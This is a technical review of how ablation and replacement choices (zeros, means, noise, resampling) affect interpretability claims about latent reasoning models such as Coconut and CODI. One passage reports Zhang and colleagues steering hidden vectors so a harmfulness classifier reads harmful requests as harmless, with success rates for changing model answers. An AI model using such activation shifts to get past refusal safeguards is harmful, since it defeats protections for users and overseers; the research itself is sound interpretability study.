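Researchers who infer how a model normally works from its response to a replacement value assume that the replacement puts the model in a realistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this assumption often goes untested and that common interventions violate it.

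They started with a geometric example. Suppose all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius r, and an experiment combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another. Combining (r, 0) and (0, r) this way can produce (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They then measured three interventions used on language models: shifting a vector by the difference between two averages, rebuilding it from a learned set of features, and swapping a learned part of it between inputs. In all three cases, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than natural vectors were from each other.

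A zero vector is likely to be off-distribution as a latent thought, but a mean vector can be too. If a value is +1 on half the problems and −1 on the other half, its average of 0 never occurs. Resampling a whole thought inserts a vector that the model actually produced, but on a different question and after different earlier thoughts, so the vector and its new context together may be unlike any normal state.

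Grant and colleagues consider some such departures harmless. If a later computation multiplies the vector h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v is harmless whenever W(h + v) = Wh, and they extend the idea to whole stretches of a network. The same test applies to zero and mean ablation, which differ only in that zero ablation also subtracts $\mu_t$. The two give the same result if nothing later in the model responds to that subtraction. If the results differ, later layers do respond to the average, but this could be because they use it or because removing it puts them in an unfamiliar state.

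Grant and colleagues construct the harmful cases in small synthetic networks, using hidden pathways that natural inputs do not activate. Such a pathway can produce the behaviour that the researcher expected, and so seem to confirm a false explanation. It can also change the behaviour in ways the experiment does not detect. In a latent reasoning model, zero ablation could make the flip rate too high or too low. It might flip an answer by disrupting later layers even though they needed nothing specific from the position, or it might leave the answer unchanged by activating a route that the model does not normally use.

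Grant and colleagues stress that whether an off-distribution replacement matters depends on the claim. If the model's answer changes when the third thought is set to zero, that experimental result is true even though the zero is off-distribution. But it is weak evidence that the third thought holds the number of months between cuts when the model runs normally.

Park and colleagues, who studied attention heads that appear when a model learns to reason, defend zero ablation as an "intentionally aggressive removal test" of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. They interpret a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal. They decided against using the mean because their prompts varied so much in length and content that no average seemed representative, and because mean ablation cut accuracy from about 60 to about 50 for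 two different groups of heads in a pilot on competition mathematics.

Zero ablation did not separate the groups cleanly either. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the same competition problems, removing the heads associated with reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.2 to 59.0, while removing heads specific to the base model lowered it more, to 53.0. In a larger model, removing either group raised accuracy on another mathematics test from 40.0 to 53.3.

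The case for zeroing is also weaker for latent thoughts than for attention heads. A head adds its output to a running sum, so zeroing that output removes its contribution completely. A latent thought is an input to the first layer, so even when it is zeroed, the layers write new values into its position. Step-specific averages are also easier to compute for latent thoughts, because every problem has the same few latent positions in the same order.

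### Zero and mean ablation on other parts of a model

Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when average activations are close to zero. Experiments on ordinary language models generally fit this. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated units, which are individual entries in the hidden vectors. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they ablated the 1% of units that responded most strongly and measured how much worse the model became at preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Across phenomena, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Average activations were very close to zero in the five models with high correlations, but often far from zero in GPT-2 XL.

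These correlations may exaggerate the agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the mean as an average over all units in all layers. If they pooled everything into one number, positive and negative activations would largely cancel, and the replacement would be close to zero. However, they say they aimed to give each unit its typical value.

The choice of replacement value also changed the comparison between selected and random units. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random ones. Mean ablation lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2. Most of that change probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two replacements are nearly the same in the other models. A high correlation between methods therefore doesn't guarantee that they will give the same result in a comparison with a control.

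Li and Subramani made a similar check on circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They used zero ablation in their main experiments, although they call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Across six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods.

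In Oskin's results, from a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but no biases, the choice of replacement value mattered more when keeping the selected components than when removing them. Removing the components with the largest contributions changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling, a spread of seven percentage points. When Oskin kept only those components at that position and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling, a spread of thirty points.

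Oskin's explanation is that most of what a model writes at a position pushes against the token it finally predicts. Replacing the other components with zeros removes that opposition, so the few that remain can produce the token more easily. The same problem could affect any experiment that restores one latent thought after overwriting the rest with zeros. The replacement value mattered less when a search chose which components to keep. The search needed a median of 16 components when the rest were set to zero, and 18 when Oskin replaced the rest with an estimate of what they normally pass along.

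Replacement values with similar average effects can still rank components differently. Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by the effect of swapping in an activation from a matched sentence with different names, which was designed to change little else. The correlation with that ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.825 for the mean, but only 0.590 for zero. GPT-2 models produced the weakest agreement both here and in the grammar experiments. GPT-2 small is one of the most common base models for latent reasoning, so a ranking of its latent positions from zero ablation alone needs checking against at least a step-specific mean.

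## Replacement values compared on latent thoughts

Researchers have also compared replacement values when ablating latent thoughts. In some models, the thoughts look indispensable with one replacement value and almost irrelevant with another. In one CODI model, changing the value altered the size of the effects but left the pattern across positions much the same.

### Six replacement values on one CODI model

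Li and colleagues compared six replacements on a CODI model built on the one-billion-parameter Llama, overwriting one latent position at a time. Three were the zero vector, the global mean and the step-specific mean. The other three added random noise to a centre c:

$$r = c + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad c = e_t(x),\ \bar\mu\ \text{or}\ \mu_t$$

Each entry of ε is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is a fixed scale. Adding noise to the original thought ablates it only partially, while replacing it with either mean plus noise ablates it totally. In d dimensions, the random displacement has a length of about σ√d, which would be about 4.5 with σ = 0.1 and Llama's 2,048 dimensions.

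Li and colleagues measured the flip rate at each position on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Replacements that changed the thought substantially gave similar trends across the six positions. Weaker or noisier replacements mostly lowered the flip rates without changing which positions stood out. Li and colleagues conclude that their findings about individual positions do not depend on using zero as the replacement value.

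The evidence for this is a qualitative comparison of heatmaps for one model on two tasks, without a correlation coefficient for the rankings. It gives some reason to trust the shape of a zero-ablation profile in that model, but not the size of the flip rates, which changed with the replacement value.

Li and colleagues had two reasons for using zero in their main experiments. The first is that zero requires no random draws or tuning, which is true. The second is that zero makes comparisons between models fairer, because the strength of the intervention does not depend on the typical size of a model's hidden states. This second argument fails because replacing a latent thought with zero moves it by the length of its vector, which can differ between positions and between models.

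Suppose the thoughts at each of two positions typically lie a distance of 2 from that position's average across problems, but the averages have lengths of 10 and 3. Mean ablation moves the thoughts at both positions by about 2. Zero ablation moves them by about √(10² + 2²) = 10.2 and √(3² + 2²) = 3.6. If the output responded in proportion to the change, the first position would look almost three times as important under zero ablation and equally important under mean ablation. Noise with a fixed σ can instead exaggerate the importance of the shorter thought, because the same noise is larger relative to its length.

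This matters less within a single CODI model than in comparisons between methods, because CODI's normalisation step gives its thoughts roughly equal lengths. Li and colleagues report that Coconut generally has higher flip rates than CODI on the same base model, but they compared the six replacements only on CODI. Part of that gap could come from a difference between the models in how far zero is from a typical thought.

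### Zero, mean and noise at every position

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) report numbers for a similar comparison. At several points during training, they replaced all the latent thoughts at once with zeros, the mean for each position, or norm-matched noise, then let the model generate its answer.

The choice of replacement value mattered most in a CODI model built on the one-billion-parameter Llama and trained on ProsQA. At the end of training, replacing latent thoughts with zeros changed 36.91% of its answers, compared with 1.40% for noise and 0.39% for the mean. Random guessing between the two candidates would change about half. Mean ablation also removes everything specific to the problem, yet more than 99% of the answers stayed the same. Nearly all the damage under zero ablation must therefore have come from removing the average or from the zeros themselves,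 although the zero result alone would suggest that the model gets much of what it needs from its latent thoughts.

On GPT-2, all three replacements had little effect on ProsQA by late in training, for both Coconut and CODI. This fits the fact that GPT-2 still adds a position embedding to a zero input and Llama does not. The two base models also differ in size and training, so the architecture may not be the whole explanation.

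Noise was sometimes more damaging than zeros. Early in Coconut's training on GPT-2, when the model had only one latent thought, replacing it with noise changed between 11% and 14% of the ProsQA answers in three training runs. Zeros changed fewer than 10%, and the mean changed at most 1%.

Jin and colleagues also trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one where the model had to write the number. In the two-option version, the replacements had similar effects at the end of training. Zeros turned 8.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, noise 7.8% and the mean 6.7%. Noise changed 87% of all answers when the model had to write the number, against 10% with two options. A model with two options will often keep its answer by chance, but that alone would not reduce 87% to 10%. The contrast also appeared when they swapped in latent thoughts from other questions,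 so it does not depend on using random vectors.

### The chess experiments

*The Weight of Silence* reports more conditions on a single model. Its author, Ishan Kshirsagar, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations. Kshirsagar then followed Coconut's curriculum, replacing the first two sections of each explanation with four latent thoughts. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on a move's quality only if the move was legal.

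Kshirsagar ran the same experiments before and after the reinforcement learning, on 100 fixed chess positions, and counted how many of the model's moves were legal. Besides an undisturbed baseline, there were five conditions:

- a fixed average, meaning one vector computed from the thoughts on 30 other boards and written into all four latent positions;
- noise, meaning a new random vector at each latent position, with the same length as that average;
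- deletion of the four latent positions;
- deletion with padding, which restored the original length with the embedding of the model's padding token;
- exact zeros in all four latent positions.

Kshirsagar later repeated the experiments on 1,000 chess positions, including the original 100, but only for the model after reinforcement learning. The p-values in the table compare each condition with the baseline in that larger sample.

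| Condition | Legal before RL (100) | Legal after RL (100) | Legal after RL (1,000) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | |
| Fixed average | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 0.82 |
| Noise | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 0.13 |
| Deletion | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 0.02 |
| Deletion with padding | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | below 0.001 |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | below 0.001 |

The 58% baseline is slightly below the 61% that Kshirsagar reports elsewhere for the same weights, which shows how much the result can vary between runs.

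Kshirsagar's comparison shows that the model can do almost entirely without its thoughts, but not with zeros in their place. Zeros left almost no legal moves before reinforcement learning and few after it, so testing only zeros would have made the thoughts seem indispensable. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed average, which contains nothing about the current board and is the same at every latent position, left legality unchanged. Noise, which removes the average direction too and keeps only a reasonable vector length, hardly changed it. Deleting the thoughts lowered legality by two percentage points in the larger sample.

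In the larger sample, most of the drop in legal moves under zeros and padding seems to come from malformed outputs rather than worse chess. Only 19.0% of the outputs under zeros had the required format, compared with 100% at baseline. Legal moves appeared in 11.3% of all outputs under zeros, or about 59% of the well-formed ones, which is close to the baseline rate. Under padding, 83.3% of outputs were well formed, and about 55% of those contained a legal move. These rates are not strictly comparable with the baseline, because the boards that still produced well-formed outputs may have been easier than average.

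A figure that Kshirsagar corrected also supports this. With zeros as the replacement value, the model after reinforcement learning played its baseline move on 14 of the 100 boards. An earlier version of the analysis gave 87.5% agreement because it left out unusable outputs. The 14% figure is the right measure of total damage, but the earlier one implies that the zeroed model produced a readable move on 16 boards and played its usual move on 14 of them.

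#### How much the average changed

The fixed average had no effect, even though writing it into every latent position was probably a real change. A step-specific mean would have changed the thoughts very little, because the thoughts at any one position were almost parallel across boards, with an average cosine of 0.99. The four positions differed much more from each other, with cosines between 0.31 and 0.64. If the fixed average weights the positions equally and the thoughts have similar lengths, its cosine with each original thought is only about 0.8.

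Even with a cosine of 0.99, there could be small differences between boards that the model might use. Replacement with noise would also have destroyed these differences, and it had no detectable effect on legality. In the larger sample, the paired results are compatible with a loss of at most about one percentage point when the replacement is the average and about three when it is noise.

Legality is a coarse measure, however. After reinforcement learning, the model played the same move as at baseline on 92% of boards when its thoughts were replaced with the average, 91% when they were replaced with noise, and 82% when they were deleted. Before reinforcement learning, it played the same move on 82% of boards with noise. The thoughts may have some influence on which move the model plays, even though the share of legal moves stays the same. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation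 between runs.

Kshirsagar argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to losing its latent thoughts. With the thoughts replaced by zeros, the model kept 1 of its 48 legal moves (2%) before reinforcement learning and 9 of 58 (16%) after it. It lost about the same number of moves each time, 47 before and 49 after, so the claim depends on measuring robustness as a proportion.

Every condition replaced all four thoughts together, so the experiments give no ranking of the individual positions. The results also come from a single training run, and the model was a weak chess player. It found the engine's preferred move about 10% of the time, roughly as often as random legal moves would. If the thoughts contributed little to the model's choice of move, replacing them may do little harm.

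### When noise is harmful

Noise can do more damage than it did in chess. Wei and colleagues tested RoT, the model trained on images of written solutions. RoT kept its accuracy when they replaced the latents with a constant, but norm-matched random vectors did as much damage as deletion. An experiment with noise alone would therefore have been misleading in the same way as zeros were in chess. A second model in the same study, which uses a fixed set of discrete codes, kept an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.53 with every replacement.

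Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, found intermediate effects. Their model, Switch, reasons in text but can choose to enter a short block of latent thoughts before returning to text. They replaced the latent thoughts with zeros or norm-matched noise, or skipped the block. On competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 that Switch had solved with the help of a latent block, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% with zeros, 81.0% with the block skipped and 90.5% with noise.

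The order is the same as in chess, but the interpretations are opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs problem-specific computation and that the answer depends on it. Kshirsagar takes the chess results as evidence that the model does not use what its thoughts contain. The loss under noise is more relevant here because noise removes nearly everything about the problem. By Li and Janson's argument about optimal ablation, the missing information accounts for a loss of at most roughly 9.5 percentage points, not 66.7.

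Even this smaller loss is uncertain. Drops of 14, 4 and 2 problems out of 21 would give exactly these three percentages, but a larger sample could too. If there were only 21 problems, the results for noise and skipping differ by just two of them. Switch also writes more than 1,700 tokens of text per problem on average, so it may be able to redo in text what it loses in the latent block. Coconut and CODI can't do this when they answer straight after their latent thoughts.

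The table gathers these results. All of them come from replacing every latent thought that the model uses.

| Model and measure | Zeros | Mean or constant | Norm-matched noise | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kshirsagar's chess model after RL, drop in legal moves | 45.4 points | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Switch, drop in accuracy on solved problems (Yang and colleagues) | 66.7 points | – | 9.5 | 19.0 |
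| RoT, drop in accuracy (Wei and colleagues) | – | 0 points | 42 | 42 |
| CODI on Llama, ProsQA, answers changed (Jin and colleagues) | 36.9% | 0.4% | 1.4% | – |

### Disturbing latent thoughts and written reasoning

Another way to judge an effect is to disturb written reasoning in the same way and see how much larger the effect is there. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on logic problems to reason either in words or with five Coconut latent thoughts.

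Their first experiment did not replace the thoughts outright. At each layer they trained a linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden vectors. They then looked for the smallest shift that made the classifier see a harmful request as harmless:

$$\min_{\varepsilon,\, v} |\varepsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(e + \varepsilon v) \le P_0, \qquad \|v\| = 1$$

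Here e is the hidden vector, v and ε are the direction and size of the shift, and P is the classifier's probability that the request is harmful. The threshold $P_0$ sets how far that probability has to fall. Zhang and colleagues applied the shift to either the written reasoning or the latent thoughts. Another language model then judged whether the answer had changed as intended.

With written reasoning, the shift worked on 50% and 58% of requests for two Llama models and on about 12% for Qwen and Falcon. With latent thoughts, it worked on 5% and 0% for the Llama models, 10% for Qwen and 0% for Falcon. The gap was large for the Llama models but small for Qwen. The contrast was clearer in a similar experiment on the personality of the model's replies, where shifting the written reasoning produced the intended personality 47% to 100% of the time and shifting the latent thoughts made little difference.

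This is weak evidence about reasoning. The shift changes one property, such as harmfulness, and leaves most of the vector unchanged. A latent thought could hold an intermediate result that the model needs and still have no influence on whether the model refuses a request. A written chain of thought also usually contains many more than five tokens, so the intervention on written reasoning could change more positions.

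The second experiment is closer to resample ablation. Zhang and colleagues swapped the latent thoughts or the written reasoning between questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before → after | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
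| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning without them. The stable accuracy on MMLU supports this for that benchmark, but between 8% and 23% of answers still changed, so the thoughts had some influence. MMLU may also depend little on latent thoughts, since many of its questions test knowledge and the models had learned to use latent thoughts on logic problems.

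The comparison with text probably overstates the difference too. Written reasoning from another question often argues for a particular option, and a model that follows it will give the wrong answer. In two of the models, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of random guessing, as it would if they followed the wrong text. Much of this drop may be what Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than the loss of useful information.

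Whether written or latent reasoning looks more fragile also depends on the size of the disturbance. In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), small amounts of noise left written reasoning unaffected because the model still chose the same tokens. Latent reasoning has no token choice to remove the noise, and its accuracy began to fall as soon as any was added. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), strong noise harmed written reasoning more, reducing its accuracy almost to zero, while the accuracy of Coconut on Llama fell from about 34% to about 20% on GSM8K. Both studies found smaller effects on ProsQA than on GSM8K for most or all of the latent methods they tested.

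### Whether the CODI and chess results conflict

Li and colleagues found that the choice of replacement made little difference to their conclusions, while in Kshirsagar's experiments it almost entirely determined the result. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared the effects of overwriting each of six positions one at a time. They note that the size of the effects depended on the replacement, but the ranking of positions can stay the same even if every effect shrinks. Kshirsagar measured the size of the effect when all the thoughts changed together.

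They do conflict if the flip rate under zero ablation is taken to measure how much the model relies on a thought's content. The chess model shows that this interpretation can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may put the model in states it would not normally reach, and their comparison of replacement values does not remove that problem when estimating the size of the effect.

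Zeros and the average might also rank positions differently, but it would take another experiment to find out. Replacing all four chess thoughts with the average did not hurt performance, so replacing just one probably wouldn't either, and the profile over positions would be flat. Zeros at single positions might still produce a peak. That peak would show where a zero does the most harm, and the stable profile that Li and colleagues saw in CODI would not extend to the chess model.

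The models may also differ in how much they use their thoughts. Replacing thoughts with step-specific means still flipped answers in the CODI model on GSM8K, and Cywinski and colleagues steered a CODI model's arithmetic by inserting thoughts with a different intermediate result. In Coconut, 87% of written-number answers changed. These results suggest that the content of latent thoughts matters more when the model has to compute a number than when it chooses between two options or looks for a legal chess move.

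## Which latent positions matter when ablated one at a time

Studies of individual latent positions disagree about which ones matter most. One found the largest effects in the middle of the sequence, another at the third and fifth positions, and another near the beginning. The results differ partly because the studies used different methods, and not all of them overwrote a single latent thought.

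### Flip rates at the six positions

Li and colleagues wrote zeros into one latent position at a time and let the model recompute everything after it. They tested Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. On GSM8K, zeroing one position changed around 10% to 20% of the answers in several models, and more in some. On CommonsenseQA, it changed fewer than 10% in most cases. The share of answers that changed tended to peak at the middle positions. It was generally higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for stronger base models.

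GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a flip rate of 15% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. A five-point gap between two positions is therefore probably real for that model, but the peak could be at a different position in another training run.

Flips also include wrong answers that become right. In the Coconut model that Jin and colleagues trained on two-option GSM8K problems, zeroing all the latent positions made 8.1% of the right answers wrong but corrected 18.0% of the wrong ones. The model answered about 87% of validation problems correctly. At that accuracy, zeroing would lose about 70 right answers per 1,000 problems and gain about 24, so about a quarter of the flips would be corrections.

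Their Coconut model was right only 35.6% of the time when it had to write the number itself. With accuracy that low, a 20% flip rate could come mostly from wrong answers changing to other wrong answers. Stronger base models have lower flip rates, perhaps partly because they have fewer near-ties between possible answers. An overwrite would then flip fewer answers even if the models used their latent thoughts just as much.

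The gap between the two tasks probably comes more from how useful the latent thoughts are. Cywinski and colleagues trained a CODI model that could also answer without latent thoughts. On GSM8K, it scored 41.6% with them and 36.7% without. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 66.9% with them and 67.2% without, so there was little benefit for an ablation to remove.

### The influence matrix

Flip rates show only what happens to the final answer. To follow the effect of an overwrite through the sequence, Li and colleagues computed an influence matrix. They overwrite the thought at position t, let the model continue, and measure its answer probabilities as they stand at a later position s. They then compare these with the probabilities at position s in a normal run. If the correct answer has tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_L$, the entry for one problem x is

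$$W_{t,s} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x) \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{overwritten}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\right)$$

They average this over all the problems. Six positions give 15 pairs in which s comes after t.

To draw the matrix as a graph, Li and colleagues drop any link weaker than a tenth of the strongest one, then keep only the strongest remaining link out of each position. Many of these links skip over neighbouring positions. In Coconut they often run from early positions to late ones, though this pattern is less extreme in CODI. Li and colleagues conclude that early thoughts can affect later ones directly.

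A transformer allows one thought to influence a much later one directly, because each position can attend to every earlier one. But the matrix cannot establish that this happens, because each entry measures a total effect. Suppose each thought directly influences only the next one. At positions 2 and 3, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, whether or not the first thought has been overwritten. At position 4, the probability is 90% normally and 10% after the overwrite. If all the wrong answers are counted as one outcome, $W_{1,2}$ and $W_{1,3}$ are zero, and $W_{1,4}$ is about 1.76. The graph would show a link from position 1 straight to position 4, even though all the influence passed through positions 2 and 3. Showing a direct route would require holding positions 2 and 3 at their original states and checking that the effect remains.

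Li and colleagues also rescale each matrix so that its entries add up to 1, then summarise it with four numbers. The table shows what those numbers would be for two simple matrices.

| Measure | Definition | All 15 entries equal | Equal links between neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | Share of influence between neighbouring positions | 0.33 | 1 |
| Span | Average distance between t and s | 2.33 | 1 |
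| Early-out | Share that starts at positions 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Late-in | Share that arrives at positions 5 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Nine of the 15 pairs start at one of the first two positions, so an early-out value of 0.60 is no sign that those positions are special.

A position can also have large entries in the matrix but a low flip rate. The overwrite may change the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable, or later thoughts may undo its effect. Li and colleagues suggest that some thoughts mainly shape later states, and that their contribution matters only once the model combines it with later computation.

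### Two positions that hold intermediate results

Cywinski and colleagues looked for particular numbers in the latent thoughts. They trained a CODI model on the one-billion-parameter Llama and tested it on word problems from 20 templates, filled in with numbers from 1 to 10. Each problem takes three steps. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24.

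Cywinski and colleagues began with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden vector to see which tokens score highest. Across 1,000 problems, the first intermediate result scored high at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth, even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer did not show up in the latent vectors. They attribute this to the written training solutions, which left out the last step.

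The model might not use a number just because a researcher can decode it. To check, they filled each template with ten combinations of numbers and overwrote one latent vector at a time. They used three replacements:

- the average vector from other problems with the same intermediate results;
- the average vector from problems with different intermediate results;
- a random vector.

Replacing a latent vector with an average of vectors that had the same results left accuracy unchanged. Using an average of vectors with different results lowered accuracy notably at the third and fifth positions and had no effect at the others. This is stronger evidence about content than zero ablation, because both replacements are averages of real latent vectors, so an unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain why only one of them lowered accuracy.

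Replacing the last two latent vectors with random ones did no harm either. These are presumably the sixth and seventh of the model's seven latent vectors, because the fifth holds a result that the model needs. If so, only replacing the sixth is informative, because CODI never feeds the seventh back into the model.

#### Moving the answer to a predicted value

A drop in accuracy after ablating a vector shows that the model needed the vector, but not how the model used it. Cywinski and colleagues therefore replaced the fifth vector with an average that represented a different second result, and worked out the answer this should produce. If the new vector represents 20 instead of 16, the team problem should give 8 + 20 = 28.

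The model almost never gave the predicted answer without an overwrite, but did so much more often with one. This worked whether the average came from the same template or from different ones, so the vector carries the number in a form that transfers between problems. A random vector produced the predicted answer much less often, which rules out general disruption. In most cases, though, the model did not switch. Cywinski and colleagues point out that the question itself still led to the original answer.

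They also removed that competing source by averaging the model's activations on the question, for each template, over 50 versions with different numbers. This kept the structure of the problem but blurred the numbers, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent vectors averaged over problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while averages over problems with different intermediate results did not help at all.

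The intermediate results are therefore enough to solve some problems without the question's numbers. Part of the remaining gap may come from templates whose last step needs a number from the question. In the modular arithmetic model that Liang and Pan studied, the answer position took the last input directly from the question.

In *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), Goyal, Peters and colleagues found a similar pattern in a CODI model built on GPT-2 small. They describe a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps carry out the operations. This seems to conflict with the result for the third and fifth positions, but the difference may only be in how the steps are counted. If the vector produced at the opening token is numbered zero instead of one, the third and fifth vectors become steps 2 and 4. Cywinski and colleagues regard the two sets of results as largely consistent.

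### The evidence for early positions

Chang and colleagues describe early latent thoughts as "critical causal hubs". Their main evidence comes from truncation, in which they keep the first k of six thoughts and discard the rest. This requires no replacement value and leaves no later thoughts to recompute. Discarding all six changed 10.7% of the answers. Keeping only the first lowered this to 8.7%, and it continued to fall as they kept more.

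The flip rate has to fall to zero when all six thoughts are kept, because nothing has changed. Its decline alone therefore does not show that early thoughts matter more than late ones. It is more informative to compare how much each additional thought lowers the flip rate. The first thought lowered it by 2.0 percentage points, close to the average of about 1.8 for the six thoughts.

Chang and colleagues also made two small edits to the second thought, $z_2$. One rotated it towards a latent thought from a similar training problem. The other moved it in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely:

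$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\,\|z_2\|\,\frac{\nabla_{z_2} L}{\|\nabla_{z_2} L\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here L is the loss on the correct answer, η is the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. The rotation changed 21.5% of the answers. The gradient step changed 24.1% and raised the log-probability of the target answer by 1.02. The second thought can therefore influence the answer, but Chang and colleagues made no matching edit at the fourth or fifth position, so the experiment cannot show that an early thought has more influence than a later one. They describe the edits as changes to cached latent vectors and do not specify whether the model recomputes the thoughts that follow.

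Their accuracy results include a rough comparison with late positions. A third method edits the last pair of latent thoughts, moving them towards the model's hidden states when it reasons in words. On GSM8K, this raised CODI's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the two edits to the second thought raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. For Coconut on the same base models, early and late edits gave similar gains. The methods differ in more than position, but these results give no reason to think early thoughts are the best place to intervene.

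#### Transplanting a whole sequence

Chang and colleagues also moved all the latent thoughts from one problem into another. This flipped only 2.5% of the answers, whereas moving a written chain of thought flipped 95.0%. Their "directional" score, meant to show whether the answer shifted towards the donor problem's answer, was 48.3% for latent thoughts and 30.0% for written reasoning. They interpret this result as the transfer of a reasoning plan.

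The paper does not define the score precisely, and the result is not strong evidence under either obvious definition. If the score is the share of problems on which the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what random changes would produce. If it is the share of flipped answers that matched the donor's, the latent transplant changed the answer to the donor's on about 1.2% of all problems, and the written transplant did so on about 28.5%.

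The flip rate was low, and thoughts from a different problem did less damage than no thoughts, so most of what this model needed from its latent positions was not specific to the problem.

### Edits and transplants in a search model

In *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite* (2026), Ecaterina Ștefănescu tested a two-layer transformer trained from scratch in the style of Coconut to decide which nodes of a graph can be reached. According to one theory, a latent thought in such a model is a weighted sum of several search branches, which lets the model explore them all at once. Ștefănescu set the success criteria for the main editing test before collecting the data, so the results could not influence them.

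The current edge of the search was almost perfectly decodable from the thoughts, with a score of 0.9979 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Performance dropped by 42.9 points without the thoughts. But removing a single branch from a thought had no effect except at the last step before the answer, even when Ștefănescu removed as much of the branch as any linear method could.

Replacing an entire thought with one from another problem had an effect of 91.7 points if the two graphs had different structures, but no effect if the problems differed only in which candidate was correct. Ștefănescu concludes that the thoughts carry the structure of the search and that the model settles on a particular answer only late.

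The last step may be an exception because the model can recover from edits to earlier thoughts. After such an edit, it can use the graph in the question to work out the missing branch again at the next step, but no steps remain after the last thought. If so, ablating an early position can have little effect because the model has more opportunities to recover, even though it normally uses the information there.

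### Why an early overwrite can disturb every later thought

The recurrence can also spread the damage from an overwrite to later thoughts. Overwriting the first latent position can change all five thoughts after it, while overwriting the fifth can change only the sixth.

In the three-position example, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values are 1, 5 and 8. Suppose each value helps determine the next, so that a change in one value produces a change twice as large in the next. Zeroing position 1 lowers its value by 1, so the values at positions 2 and 3 fall by 2 and 4. The total change in the score is −0.6 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −1.6, of which only −0.6 comes directly from position 1.

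| Change in score after zeroing | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later values held fixed | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Later values recomputed, change halves each time | −0.78 | −1.75 | −0.8 |
| Later values recomputed, change doubles each time | −1.6 | −2.5 | −0.8 |

Ablating position 1 has the smallest effect when the later values stay fixed. When changes grow along the chain, ablating it has twice the effect of ablating position 3, although the attention weights and original values are the same in both cases.

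Liang and Pan saw something close to this in their small CODI model. They paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, then copied the hidden vectors from one problem into the other at a single latent position. The table's last column shows the results of their masking experiment, in which the answer position could attend to only one latent position.

| Latent position | Answer changed after the swap | Answer became the other problem's | Accuracy with only this position available |
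|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| 4 | – | – | 80% |
| 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| 6 | none | none | 28% |
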